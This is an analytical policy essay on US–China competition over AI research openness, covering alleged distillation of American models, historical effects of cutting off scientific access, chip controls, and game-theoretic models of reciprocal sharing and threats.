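On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar's select committee published a joint report on Chinese AI models. Its third finding is that much of China's "apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The two chairmen wrote in the foreword that Beijing was "using stolen intelligence to close the gap". The committees drew on the September advisory, classified briefings and talks with American developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House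 Says* (2026), they also cited a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms sell about $500 million of training data a year to Chinese laboratories. Those sales are lawful and involve neither fraud nor open research.

Ryan Fedasiuk, the American Enterprise Institute scholar who expects China to close its best models, wants Washington to sanction Chinese laboratories that commit fraud. But in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026), he argues that distillation explains less of Chinese laboratories' recent performance than many in Washington would like to believe. DeepSeek's gain in efficiency with R1 came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning, and Moonshot developed its own way of making many AI agents work together. In his view, stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

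The two readings conflict less than they seem to. A laboratory can copy answers and invent methods at the same time, and DeepSeek may have trained R1 with a new algorithm on partly copied examples, as the agencies allege. The readings differ on whether the copying was necessary. The committees present evidence that extraction happened on a large scale, while Fedasiuk presents evidence that some important advances did not come from it. Fedasiuk's argument about the word "rests" is stronger, because showing that a laboratory used copied answers does not show that it depended on them.

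The dates of one alleged case support the same conclusion. American officials accuse Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on data from Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June 2026, five weeks before Moonshot announced K3, and the Commerce Department's order made it unavailable for about half of that time. Moonshot could therefore have used it for less than three weeks, which is enough time to improve the last stages of training but probably not to build the foundation of so large a model. Earlier Claude models may also have contributed.

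### Why publishing less would not stop it

Extraction works on models that are already closed. The agencies named Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as the targets. Distilling one of these models requires only its answers, which every paying customer receives.

Ending open publication would therefore not stop this copying, and could increase it, because a laboratory that can no longer read about a method has more reason to copy the behaviour of a model that uses it. Refusing service to China would not help either, since the false accounts exist to get around such refusals. CNAS adds that once one Chinese developer has absorbed the gains, others can distil them from its model. The measures that might work are better detection of false accounts, information sharing between companies and penalties for fraud, none of which involves restricting papers.

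The remedy also has to target deceptive distillation specifically, because distillation in general is too common to ban. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others asked policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with taking data without authorisation. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

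### What America takes from China

American companies now build on Chinese open-weight models much as Chinese companies once built on Llama. The November report describes three. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One answers about 80,000 messages a day from guests and hosts, and another summarises around 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, has made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but replacing one would take up to six months. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an independent developer noticed.

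Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. By the standard Demis Hassabis applied to "freeloaders", the two companies took without contributing, though the developers published their weights so that others could use them this way. In a letter to DoorDash, published in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), Moolenaar and his fellow chairman, Andrew Garbarino, accepted that Chinese models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation. According to Bot Mutiny, the committees put Chinese models at 41% of downloads from the leading repository over a year. The best American open model ranked tenth in an independent comparison, behind six Chinese ones.

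The chairmen treat all this as a danger and compare it with Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a security analyst who sees a familiar Chinese strategy of using state money to kill competition. The worry is reasonable, since a company that builds on a foreign model depends on its maker for the next version. But it assumes that a developer gains influence by giving its work away. If Alibaba gains influence this way, so did Meta and the American laboratories that shaped the field by publishing. The committees therefore cannot easily count Chinese openness as a pure gain for China while counting American openness as a pure loss.

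American developers have also taken methods from China. In 2021 Su Jianlin and colleagues at Zhuiyi, a company in Shenzhen, published a way for language models to represent each word's position in a text. Meta used it in Llama, and DeepSeek uses it too. The Allen Institute for AI has trained open models with the reinforcement-learning algorithm that DeepSeek published. In 2015 researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing published the design that made very deep neural networks practical. Because Microsoft is American, this case shows how hard it can be to assign a discovery to a state.

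### Who reads whom

Citations allow a broader comparison, though scientists cite for many reasons and use much that they never cite. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026), which covers all of science, reports that China's tendency to cite American work is far stronger than the American tendency to cite Chinese work, which is almost nonexistent. Raw totals can mislead because they include each country's citations to itself. *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (2026) reports that leaving these out moves China from second to fourth place for influence in top journals over the period 2000 to 2021.

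One explanation is that Chinese research was not as good. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Who stands on the shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, tested this in chemistry, where China is unusually strong. They collected 78,541 articles led between 2000 and 2018 by 751 of the world's most productive chemists outside the United States, 156 of them in China. They matched each Chinese article with articles of similar quality from other countries and compared how often purely American teams cited them.

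American teams were 28% less likely to cite Chinese chemistry articles. No other leading country in chemistry had a similar discount, and Swiss and German articles received slightly more citations than expected. Prejudice against Chinese names does not seem to be the reason, because researchers with Chinese names who worked outside China saw no similar discount. The same pattern appeared in the scientific papers that American patents cite. The discount was half as large for Chinese chemists who had trained in the United States.

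Qiu and colleagues studied chemistry, and their result may not hold in AI, where papers appear online at once and everyone follows the same benchmarks. But there are signs of a similar split. *One Venue, Two Conferences* reports that at NeurIPS, American and Chinese institutions cite each other's papers much less than their own. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, compared three decades of AI papers with what random linking would produce and found that the two countries had long diverged. Meanwhile, there is more Chinese research to read. Articles led from China made up 40% of those published in 2025 by the Association for Computing Machinery, a large American publisher of computer science, double the share in 2020, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

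The Chinese chemistry articles appeared in leading international journals, open to Americans on the same terms as German ones. Chinese secrecy was not why Americans used them less, so demanding more Chinese openness would not have changed that. Unequal citations are therefore weak evidence that one side is closed. The finding about training is also a problem for anyone who wants fewer Chinese students, since American training seems to be one way Chinese results reach American readers.

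### How long would rediscovery have taken?

The gain from an open method is the time it saves. If a laboratory would have found the method by itself in eight months but reads it after one, it gains seven months. Measuring this gain requires knowing when the laboratory would have succeeded if nobody had published, which cannot be observed.

CNAS describes an experiment that would show how much a Chinese model gained from extraction. An analyst would train the model twice under identical conditions, once with the copied data and once without. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding and science than on abstract puzzles. This could mean that developers copied the skills easiest to copy, or that they spent limited resources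 on the skills customers pay for.

The gap between the two countries' best models is a cruder indicator. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited to Congress. Chinese developers could draw on open papers, open weights and extraction during that period, so the gap would presumably have been longer without them. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped describing how they build their best models during the same years. If their publications had been China's main source, the gap should have widened noticeably, and there is little sign that it has. DeepSeek's estimate of its own lag in 2026 was shorter than the seven-month average.

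One episode comes close to a test of how much closed states gain from open research. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. It kept the training method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on mathematics and coding, and explained how it had trained the model. American agencies say DeepSeek had been distilling American models since late 2024 to make training data for R1. DeepSeek's researchers told *Nature*'s referees that they had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

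Whoever is right, secrecy gave OpenAI a lead of about four months over DeepSeek, so publishing the method on the first day could have saved DeepSeek at most about that long. This is a single case, and a laboratory could test the method with modest computing power. Secrecy would probably last longer for something that takes enormous training runs to discover.

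## What happens to science when access is cut off?

American computer scientists often assume that closing off science harms progress. In *Reclaiming the Future* (2025), a position paper for the Computing Research Association, Aiken, Jensen and colleagues wrote that restricting how scientists interact "inevitably slows the rate of progress", but they did not measure the effect. Economists have tried to measure it in three episodes: the First World War and the boycott that followed, the opening of Soviet mathematics after 1990, and the tension between the United States and China since 2018. They found losses in all three, but different people bore them. None of these economists estimated the value of the security that a government might gain by restricting access.

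### The boycott of German science

Before 1914, German scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. The war divided the scientific world into an Allied camp, led by Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp of Germany, Austria-Hungary, Bulgaria and the Ottoman Empire. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, 14 of them Nobel laureates in science, publicly supported their army's actions in Belgium. After the war, Allied scientists themselves organised a boycott to punish colleagues for supporting it. They founded an International Research Council whose statutes excluded the Central countries, and they kept Germans out of every international conference in 1919 and about half of those held in 1925. The boycott ended in June 1926.

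Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, estimated how much research still passed between the enemy camps of the First World War, partly from the stamps that Harvard's librarians put on journals as they arrived. One German chemistry journal took 26 days to reach Harvard before the war, about 500 days in 1917, and still about 100 in the early 1920s. They also traced citations in 160 leading journals. After 1914, the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by 22 percentage points relative to the share going to research from home, a drop of about 85%. Citations to recent work from friendly foreign countries fell by about half.

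Scientists kept citing the other camp's prewar papers much as they had before, which suggests that citations of newer papers fell because scientists had not seen them. If they had been reading the newer papers and refusing to cite them out of hostility, they would probably have cited fewer of the prewar papers too.

Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on output by comparing scientists whose fields had relied on the enemy's best research with scientists whose fields had relied on research from home. American biochemists had relied heavily on Germany. Before the war, 32% of their citations to top research were to work from the enemy camp, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year relative to the biologists. The estimated loss was 55% for physicists in Italy, who had depended on the enemy camp more than almost anyone.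 In fields like American biochemistry, scientists' already low chance of writing a paper that earned a Nobel nomination fell almost to zero. They also coined fewer of the new technical terms that later appeared in patents.

When access was cut off, scientists who had relied on the other camp's top 1% of papers lost about twice as much output as those who had relied on its top 3%. The fall in the number of papers published was also 5 to 15 times as large for the more prolific half of scientists as for the less prolific half.

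The main weakness of the study is that the boycott directly followed a war, which also disrupted research in other ways. To address this, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists within the same field, camp and year, allowed for each country's war deaths, checked some 6,500 obituaries, and repeated the analysis without chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas. The results held, so lost access to research probably explains much of the decline. But these checks cannot separate the effect of the boycott from that of the wartime break in contact. Citations to the other camp were down 22 points during the war, 25 during the boycott and 19 afterwards. Reopening did not quickly close the gap in output, which remained in 1930, four years after the boycott ended.

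Iaria and colleagues did not estimate the loss of output separately for each camp, so their results cannot show whether the Allies, who imposed the boycott, lost more than the Germans. The fall in citations was somewhat larger among Allied scientists. Among American scientists alone, output declined after 1914 in the fields that had relied on the other camp, although the statistical evidence is borderline. The boycott evidently harmed the side that imposed it, especially the scientists who had depended on German work. Scientists in neutral countries such as Switzerland and Sweden fared better, at least in what they could read, and their citations to foreign research did not fall. In 1922 neutral scientists proposed inviting the Central countries into the council, but the Allied majority refused.

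### The opening of Soviet mathematics

The Soviet Union is the opposite case, a closed country that opened suddenly. In 1936 a campaign in the newspaper Pravda accused Nikolai Luzin, a leading Moscow mathematician, of saving his main results for foreign journals. After that, Soviet mathematicians published almost entirely in Russian and at home. Officials opened letters to and from abroad, and nobody could publish a paper without special permission. Even at the end of the Soviet period, Moscow's international telephone exchange had only 16 circuits to the United States. Mathematicians in the two countries came to focus on different fields, the Soviets on differential equations and the Americans on statistics and operations research.

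American organisations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, but Americans often did not read the translations. In January 1962 NASA announced that a satellite had discovered a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had found the same belt in 1959, and the discovery had already been reported in English twice.

When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, told the New York Times in 1990 that a Soviet visitor had shown him a way into a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. American mathematicians roughly tripled the share of their citations that went to Soviet work, and their citations to papers Soviets had written before the collapse rose by 40% relative to the earlier trend. Many of those old papers had been available for years, so it probably mattered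 that people who understood them were now nearby or reachable by phone.

*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, by Borjas and Doran, covers 29,392 mathematicians who were active in the United States before 1990. It measures how closely each one's fields matched those that Soviets favoured, then compares the output of mathematicians with and without a close match, before and after 1992. Those whose fields matched perfectly published about 2.2 fewer papers between 1992 and 2008 than those whose fields did not match at all, a loss of about a third relative to the American average of 6.8 papers in that period.

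They also predicted how much Americans would have published in the 1990s, based on their earlier careers, and compared this with what happened.

| Papers per year in the United States, 1992–1999 | Predicted from earlier careers | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Americans whose fields overlapped most with Soviet work | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Americans in the middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans whose fields overlapped least | 901 | 1,253 |
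| Soviet émigrés | – | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,246 |

The difference between the two totals is not statistically significant. A separate calculation up to 2008 gave a slightly larger total than predicted, but that difference was not significant either. As far as Borjas and Doran could tell, the Soviet mathematicians replaced American output and added little to it.

Their explanation is that the number of university posts hardly changed. American mathematics departments that awarded doctorates employed 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. Some Americans who lost out to the newcomers moved to lower-ranked universities, where they had less time for research, and others left research.

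This result counts against the view that openness always adds to knowledge. But Borjas and Doran studied a case in which people and ideas arrived together, and the competition for jobs came mainly from the people. When they compared 26 countries that had received different numbers of émigrés, they concluded that competition for both jobs and journal space had mattered. Counting papers may also hide a gain, because journals have limited space and a paper that solves a 20-year-old problem counts the same as a minor one. Citations to American mathematics were higher than predicted once the émigrés were included, though again the difference was not significant.

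Later studies of the same event looked at how mathematicians adapted. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, compared areas of theoretical mathematics where Soviet work was plentiful with areas where it was scarce. After 1990, research teams grew faster where Soviet work was plentiful, and citations to earlier Soviet research rose more there. Agrawal and colleagues took this as a sign that people need more collaborators when there is more to know. *The Pace of Change and Creative Performance* adds that generalists did best in areas that changed slowly, while specialists gained an advantage where the pace of change rose. Together, these results suggest that the gains from newly opened research go to people who already have the expertise to use it, but neither shows whether mathematics as a whole advanced faster.

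All of these studies measured the effects of the opening, so none of them estimated how much the earlier closure had harmed each side. The Soviet side probably lost more. Borjas and Doran quote a mathematician who worked under the system and blamed its controls for the "degradation" of Soviet science. There is also a hint of this in their data, where émigrés to the United States published about 1.3 papers a year between 1978 and 1991 and 1.6 a year from 1992 to 2008, while the average American's rate fell slightly. The comparison makes the émigrés look more productive than they were as a group, because the data include only those who kept publishing after they left. The American loss is harder to see, since it consists of problems like Diaconis's that stayed unsolved for longer than they needed to.

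### The United States and China since 2018

American and Chinese researchers wrote about 55,000 papers together in 2017 and about 45,000 in 2022, a fall of almost a fifth. This fall is a poor measure of the harm to science because the pandemic stopped most travel between the countries for much of that time, and researchers who stop working together may still publish separately.

American policy also changed in 2018. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) began investigating grant-holders' foreign ties, and in November the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and trade-secret theft. The initiative also brought charges against academics over undisclosed Chinese ties before it ended in February 2022. Three groups of economists and political scientists have tried to measure the effects.

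Ruixue Jia and three co-authors studied the NIH investigations using the publications of more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021. They compared scientists who had worked with colleagues in China to those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. After 2018 the first group became less productive relative to the second, and the difference was clearer when the researchers accounted for the papers' influence. It was also larger in fields that had received more NIH money and worked more with China. The comparison is sensible because a general decline in international work would have affected both groups. But the last two years of the data fall in the pandemic, which may have affected work with China differently from work with other countries.

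Philippe Aghion and co-authors compared Chinese researchers who had previously written with Americans with those who had previously written with Europeans. After the China Initiative began, the average quality of the first group's papers fell, as did the standing of their co-authors. The most productive researchers and those in fields that Americans dominated were affected most. The first group also turned away from American co-authors and towards more basic research. However, quality is commonly measured by citations, and a Chinese scientist with fewer American collaborators may also have fewer American readers, and so receive fewer citations for work that is just as good.

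A 2024 study by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and two co-authors found that between 2016 and 2019 ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who enrolled became 4% less likely to stay in the United States afterwards. Both groups became more likely to go to another English-speaking country. Scientists in China cited American research much less than before, while American scientists cited Chinese research as often as before. The average productivity of scientists in China did not fall, but that of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2% to 6%. These changes cannot be attributed to any one policy, because the trade war, tighter visa rules and public hostility towards China all came at about the same time.

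The findings about China seem to conflict because they concern different people. Aghion's group studied Chinese researchers with American partners, who had the most to lose, while Flynn's group averaged over scientists in China, most of whom had probably never worked with an American. A country can therefore hurt a rival's best-connected scientists without much affecting the rival's science as a whole. The clearest loss of output in these studies was among researchers at laboratories in the United States, the country that tightened its rules. Fear seems to have caused some of this loss, since many of the scientists who cut back were never under investigation.

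All three studies mostly describe biology, medicine and science in general. They also end before Chinese AI models came close to the American ones.

### American chip controls and Chinese open models

The nearest equivalent for AI concerns computer chips. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) asked whether American restrictions were linked to the growth of open AI in China. They compared the number of GitHub forks (copies of a project that developers make to use or change it) in the weeks around four American measures: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, and the October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024 controls on advanced chips and related technology.

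Around these dates, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 a week per project among developers classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those classed as American. Jin and colleagues also compared language-model projects with other projects, to remove changes that affected all of a country's developers alike. The differences were largest around the chip controls. Research on making models cheaper to run also grew faster in China than in the United States after October 2022.

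The design does not support the claim that the controls caused any of this, and Jin and colleagues are careful to write "associated with". There are at least four problems:

- **Location.** The researchers did not know where developers were, so they guessed from the time of day. They counted any fork made before 18:00 as Chinese and any later one as American. GitHub records times in Coordinated Universal Time, and on that clock the "Chinese" hours include the whole European working day and the morning in New York.
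- **The starting point.** They measured each change from the week before the announcement. For the controls of 7 October 2022, that week was China's National Day holiday, when many developers were off work. Activity would have risen the following week with or without new controls. The comparison with other projects removes some of this effect, but perhaps not all of it.
- **Other events.** DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after the last set of controls. Chinese interest in language models would have jumped anyway.
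- **Earlier policy.** China's government was already promoting open-source software in its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, before any of the four measures.

More forking also does not mean that Chinese companies released more of their own work. A developer in Shanghai who forks Meta's Llama is using an American model, and Jin and colleagues report that Chinese developers copied American models extensively. The number of open Chinese models did grow quickly after 2022, but so did the number of language models of every kind. The figures on research into cheaper models have a similar weakness. They compare numbers of papers, which would shift in China's favour if its AI research were growing faster overall.

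Even if the controls did cause the growth, they restricted chips, and limits on ideas work differently. A government can at least partly block chip shipments to a country, which leaves buyers there with less computing power and a reason to look for methods that need less of it and to share models that others can adapt. The chip controls did not stop anyone in China from reading American papers or downloading American models. If American laboratories had withheld their methods instead, Chinese developers would have had the chips but less to read, and would have had to use some of their computing power to rediscover those methods. The study does not show how they would have responded.

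Jin and colleagues did not estimate which country lost more, but both lost something. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier rules. When the US government began requiring licences for a later chip of this kind, the H20, Nvidia had to write off billions of dollars of inventory.

### How much of this applies to frontier AI?

The boycott did its damage largely by keeping journals from readers. No government can do that to AI papers, which spread within days, so a new boycott would do less harm than the old one. It would still do some, because people know things that papers leave out. Iaria and colleagues argue that the main difficulty today is recognising the few important papers among millions, and that personal contact with leading scientists helps. The Soviet translations that Americans left unread support this. AI researchers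 depend on contact somewhat less than mathematicians did, since they can run each other's code to test claims.

A second difference is where the work happens. The 8,734 scientists whose output Iaria and colleagues tracked all held university posts and published their findings. The most advanced AI work now takes place inside a few companies that do not publish their best methods. If access to the top 1% of research matters as much as it did in 1914, many university researchers in the United States and China have already suffered a serious loss without any foreign state shutting them out. A ban on joint university papers would therefore barely affect frontier research. Rules about whom companies may hire would matter much more, since company staff learn the unpublished methods.

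The Soviet result about crowding out probably carries over least to AI, because it depended on a fixed number of university posts, whereas AI companies have been able to add jobs when they found good people. An engineer from Beijing who joins an American AI company is less likely to push out an American than a professor from Moscow was in 1992. The result may still hold in university departments, where money and posts are scarce.

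The finding most relevant to AI is that closure hurts scientists in proportion to how much they relied on the other side. American AI researchers relied little on China in 2018, and studies of the following years reflect that, but the situation has since changed. Jin and colleagues found that researchers in the two countries now mention Chinese open models in their papers at broadly similar rates. American patents rarely mention these models, though Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use them and prefer not to say so. American university groups have particular reason to work with Chinese models because they can rarely examine the internals of the best American ones. If both countries cut off access to their models, those groups would be in much the same position as American biochemists in 1914.

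## Can the threat of closing make a closed state open up?

When a government closes its research, it hurts the foreign scientists who relied on it. The threat of closure should change another government's conduct only if that government would lose more from the closure than it gains by holding back its own work, a comparison that game theory makes exact.

### Sharing as a repeated game

Suppose two states decide each year whether to share their research or withhold it. When one state shares, the other gains b and the sharer loses c in advantage. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* sets out the payoffs. Each state gets b − c if both share and 0 if both withhold. If only one shares, it gets −c and the other gets b. If b is larger than c, both states do better when both share than when neither does.

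In a single round, each state should withhold, because that saves c whatever the other does. In a repeated game, a state also has to consider how the other will respond. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. A patient government that expects the relationship to last has a d close to 1.

Suppose each state responds to any withholding by withholding permanently. A state that always shares gets b − c every period, for a total of (b − c)/(1 − d). A state that withholds gets b once, while the other is still sharing, and 0 after that. Sharing is at least as good when (b − c)/(1 − d) ≥ b, which simplifies to d ≥ c/b. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023) calls this the classical condition for cooperation. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold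 for computer programs that learn from their own experience.

The classical game assumes that a state can take away everything it used to share. Now let a share L of the open state's withheld research leak to the closed state, while nothing leaks the other way. When the closed state stops sharing, it still gets b in the first period. In every later period it gets Lb instead of 0, so withholding is worth b + dLb/(1 − d). The closed state keeps sharing only if

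(b − c)/(1 − d) ≥ b + dLb/(1 − d), which simplifies to d ≥ c/(b(1 − L)).

The punishment is therefore only as large as b(1 − L), the part of the benefit that the open state can actually take away.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the closed state keeps sharing if d is at least 1/3 when nothing leaks, or at least 2/3 when half leaks. When two-thirds or more leaks, d would have to be at least 1, so the threat cannot work on any state that discounts the future. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured b, c or L for AI research.

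OpenAI kept the method behind its o1 model secret, but DeepSeek matched the model after about four months, which gives a rough idea of how high leakage can be. If such a method stays valuable for a year, a rival that has it after four months still gets two-thirds of its value, the level at which the threat fails in the example. Hosted access leaks too. Anthropic does not serve Chinese companies, yet The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) reported that Alibaba was barring its employees from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10 July 2026. The ban suggests that Alibaba's staff could get the tool anyway.

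### Shorter and later punishments

Permanent closure is the harshest punishment, so it sets the lowest threshold for d, but governments rarely close anything permanently. Geng and colleagues also studied a more forgiving strategy, in which both sides withhold for one round and then start sharing again. Without leakage, it works only if d is above c/(b − c). With leakage, the closed state loses b(1 − L) during that round but saves c, so the condition becomes d ≥ c/(b(1 − L) − c).

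A state may also withhold research for some time before anyone notices. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analysed this problem for two companies that can either race to build more powerful AI or hold back for safety. The threat that its rival will race in the future can keep a company from racing now. But if each company's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model, a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In the sharing game, if the closed state can withhold for n periods before the other side responds, the condition becomes dⁿ ≥ c/(b(1 − L)).

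The table gives the lowest d at which the closed state keeps sharing, again with b = 3 and c = 1.

| Share that leaks | Permanent closure | Closure for one period | Permanent closure after two periods of undetected withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| A quarter | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Half | 0.67 | Never works | 0.82 |
| Two-thirds | Never works | Never works | Never works |

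A one-period closure stops working once a third of the research leaks, which is a problem for governments that want a mild and reversible penalty. Closure is also hard to detect in research because a cancelled paper leaves no trace, although CNKI's decision to cut off its foreign subscribers was widely noticed.

### Harm at home, willing sharers and false alarms

Closing also harms the state that closes, as the loss of output at American laboratories after 2018 suggests. This harm is h per period. If leaked research harms its owner as much as research given away, closing saves the open state only c(1 − L). With c = 1 and half the research leaking, closing saves 0.5, so if h is greater than 0.5, the open state is better off sharing even with a state that gives nothing back. The other government can work this out and ignore the threat. When the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's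 newest models in June 2026, American customers lost access too, and the order lasted 18 days.

Some sharing needs no threat because the sharer gains from it. Chinese developers keep releasing their weights even though they cannot charge for downloads. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, offers five possible explanations and notes that several may operate together. USCC describes a Chinese strategy of leading through widespread adoption and constant improvement. In the game, c is negative for these developers, so they share regardless of what America does.

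If c turns positive, the reason is likely to be money or domestic policy. Technicians at Moonshot told a writer for The Strategist that the company's researchers favoured openness while its marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models. Government support also played a substantial part in the growth of Chinese open models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, and may not continue. An American threat to publish less would have little effect on either factor.

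The cost of opening can also be too high for any threat to work. If the Chinese officials who reviewed CNKI think that opening the database endangers the state, the cost c may exceed the benefit b, and no value of d is high enough even without leakage. The punishment also falls on computer scientists who had no say over the database, not on those officials.

Around 1980, the American political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments in which programs played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against one another. The winner was tit-for-tat, a simple program that cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod attributed its success to never defecting first, retaliating promptly, forgiving as soon as the other side cooperated again, and being easy for opponents to understand.

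In Axelrod's first tournaments, each program knew exactly what its opponent had done. Strict tit-for-tat does much worse when programs sometimes misread a move. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are sharing and one wrongly believes that the other withheld. The mistaken player withholds in response, the other retaliates, and they take turns withholding until another error breaks the pattern. With b = 3 and c = 1, each then averages 1 per period instead of 2. Under permanent retaliation, a single error reduces both players' payoffs to 0 per period.

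Axelrod and Jianzhong Wu compared ways to handle errors in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995). A generous version of tit-for-tat, which sometimes lets a defection pass, did well against players that had not adapted to errors. Against players that had adapted, cooperation recovered faster with a contrite version, which accepts punishment for its own mistaken defections without retaliating.

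Errors are easy to make in research security. In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with hiding ties to China, and it dropped the case a year later. Governments could make similar errors in the distillation dispute. If Chinese leaders believe their own denial of the fraud, they will see American penalties as an unprovoked attack and retaliate, even if the accusation is true.

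America's allies may also stay open. American co-authorship with China has fallen since 2018, while China's collaboration with the European Union has continued to grow, according to CSIS. The Quincy Institute reports that China has been spreading its partnerships across continental Europe, Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Africa, partly so that one country's restrictions do less damage. If America's allies supply 1 of the 3 units of benefit in the example and half of America's withheld work leaks, America can take away only 1 unit. The closed state saves the same amount by withholding, so the threat fails again.

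### When conditions won access

The clearest success in science involved the Soviet Union. In January 1958 Washington and Moscow signed an exchange agreement based on equal numbers, with 20 graduate students from each side in the first year. It gave American scholars places in Soviet universities that had been closed to almost all foreigners. This kind of bargain works well for people because each side can count them and refuse them entry. But the exchange was unequal in value, since the Soviets mostly sent scientists and engineers while many of the Americans worked on history or literature. In the early 1980s, American officials were still complaining that the exchanges were not reciprocal.

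In a more recent example, the United States and China agreed in November 2014 to issue each other's tourists and business travellers visas valid for up to ten years instead of one, and students visas valid for up to five. Each government offered to open further, and neither had to threaten to close.

Trade has the longest record of threats. A US law known as Section 301 lets Washington impose tariffs on countries whose trade practices it considers unfair. The economists Thomas Bayard and Kimberly Elliott examined 72 such cases up to the early 1990s and judged that the United States had achieved at least part of its aim in about half. Threats worked better against countries that relied heavily on the American market, which is consistent with the game because those countries had the most to lose. But a tariff has little leakage and falls on the goods of one country.

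American negotiators obtained every major change they wanted in the 2024 US-China science agreement, including clauses on data and researchers' safety, but there is little sign that either side has used the new provisions. China's 2019 change to its rules on imported technology was more concrete, and it followed both a World Trade Organization case and American tariffs. Washington had objected to a specific regulation, which Beijing could repeal more easily than it could fulfil a general promise to be more open.

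China has used conditional access successfully too. On 29 September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists. China's commerce ministry replied ten days later, according to Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) explains that the new controls covered rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets and many electronics, and reached some goods made abroad with Chinese materials, much as American rules do. At the end of October, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to suspend both measures for a year.

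In the game's terms, this seems to have worked because b was high and L was low. China refines most of the world's rare earths, and other countries would need years to build enough refineries of their own. Magnets, unlike research papers, also cannot be downloaded. In AI research, b is lower and L is higher.

### When conditions brought counter-restrictions

A US demand for reciprocity in journalists' access first led to less access on both sides, and a later agreement with China restored only part of it. In March 2020 the Trump administration, citing reciprocity, capped the number of staff that five Chinese state media outlets could employ in the United States. About two weeks later China expelled American reporters who worked for three leading newspapers. In November 2021 the two governments agreed to ease visa rules for each other's journalists.

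In June 2025 the European Union barred Chinese companies from large public contracts for medical devices because China had kept European suppliers out of its hospitals' purchasing. This was specific reciprocity under a law written for that purpose, and the Union offered to lift the bar if China opened its market. China responded about two weeks later with a similar bar on European suppliers.

In May 2025 the United States threatened to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, a threat CSIS quotes. Two weeks later, Trump announced a deal in which China would supply rare earths and Chinese students could keep coming. Research access had become leverage in a dispute over minerals, and American researchers gained no access to Chinese laboratories or data from the deal.

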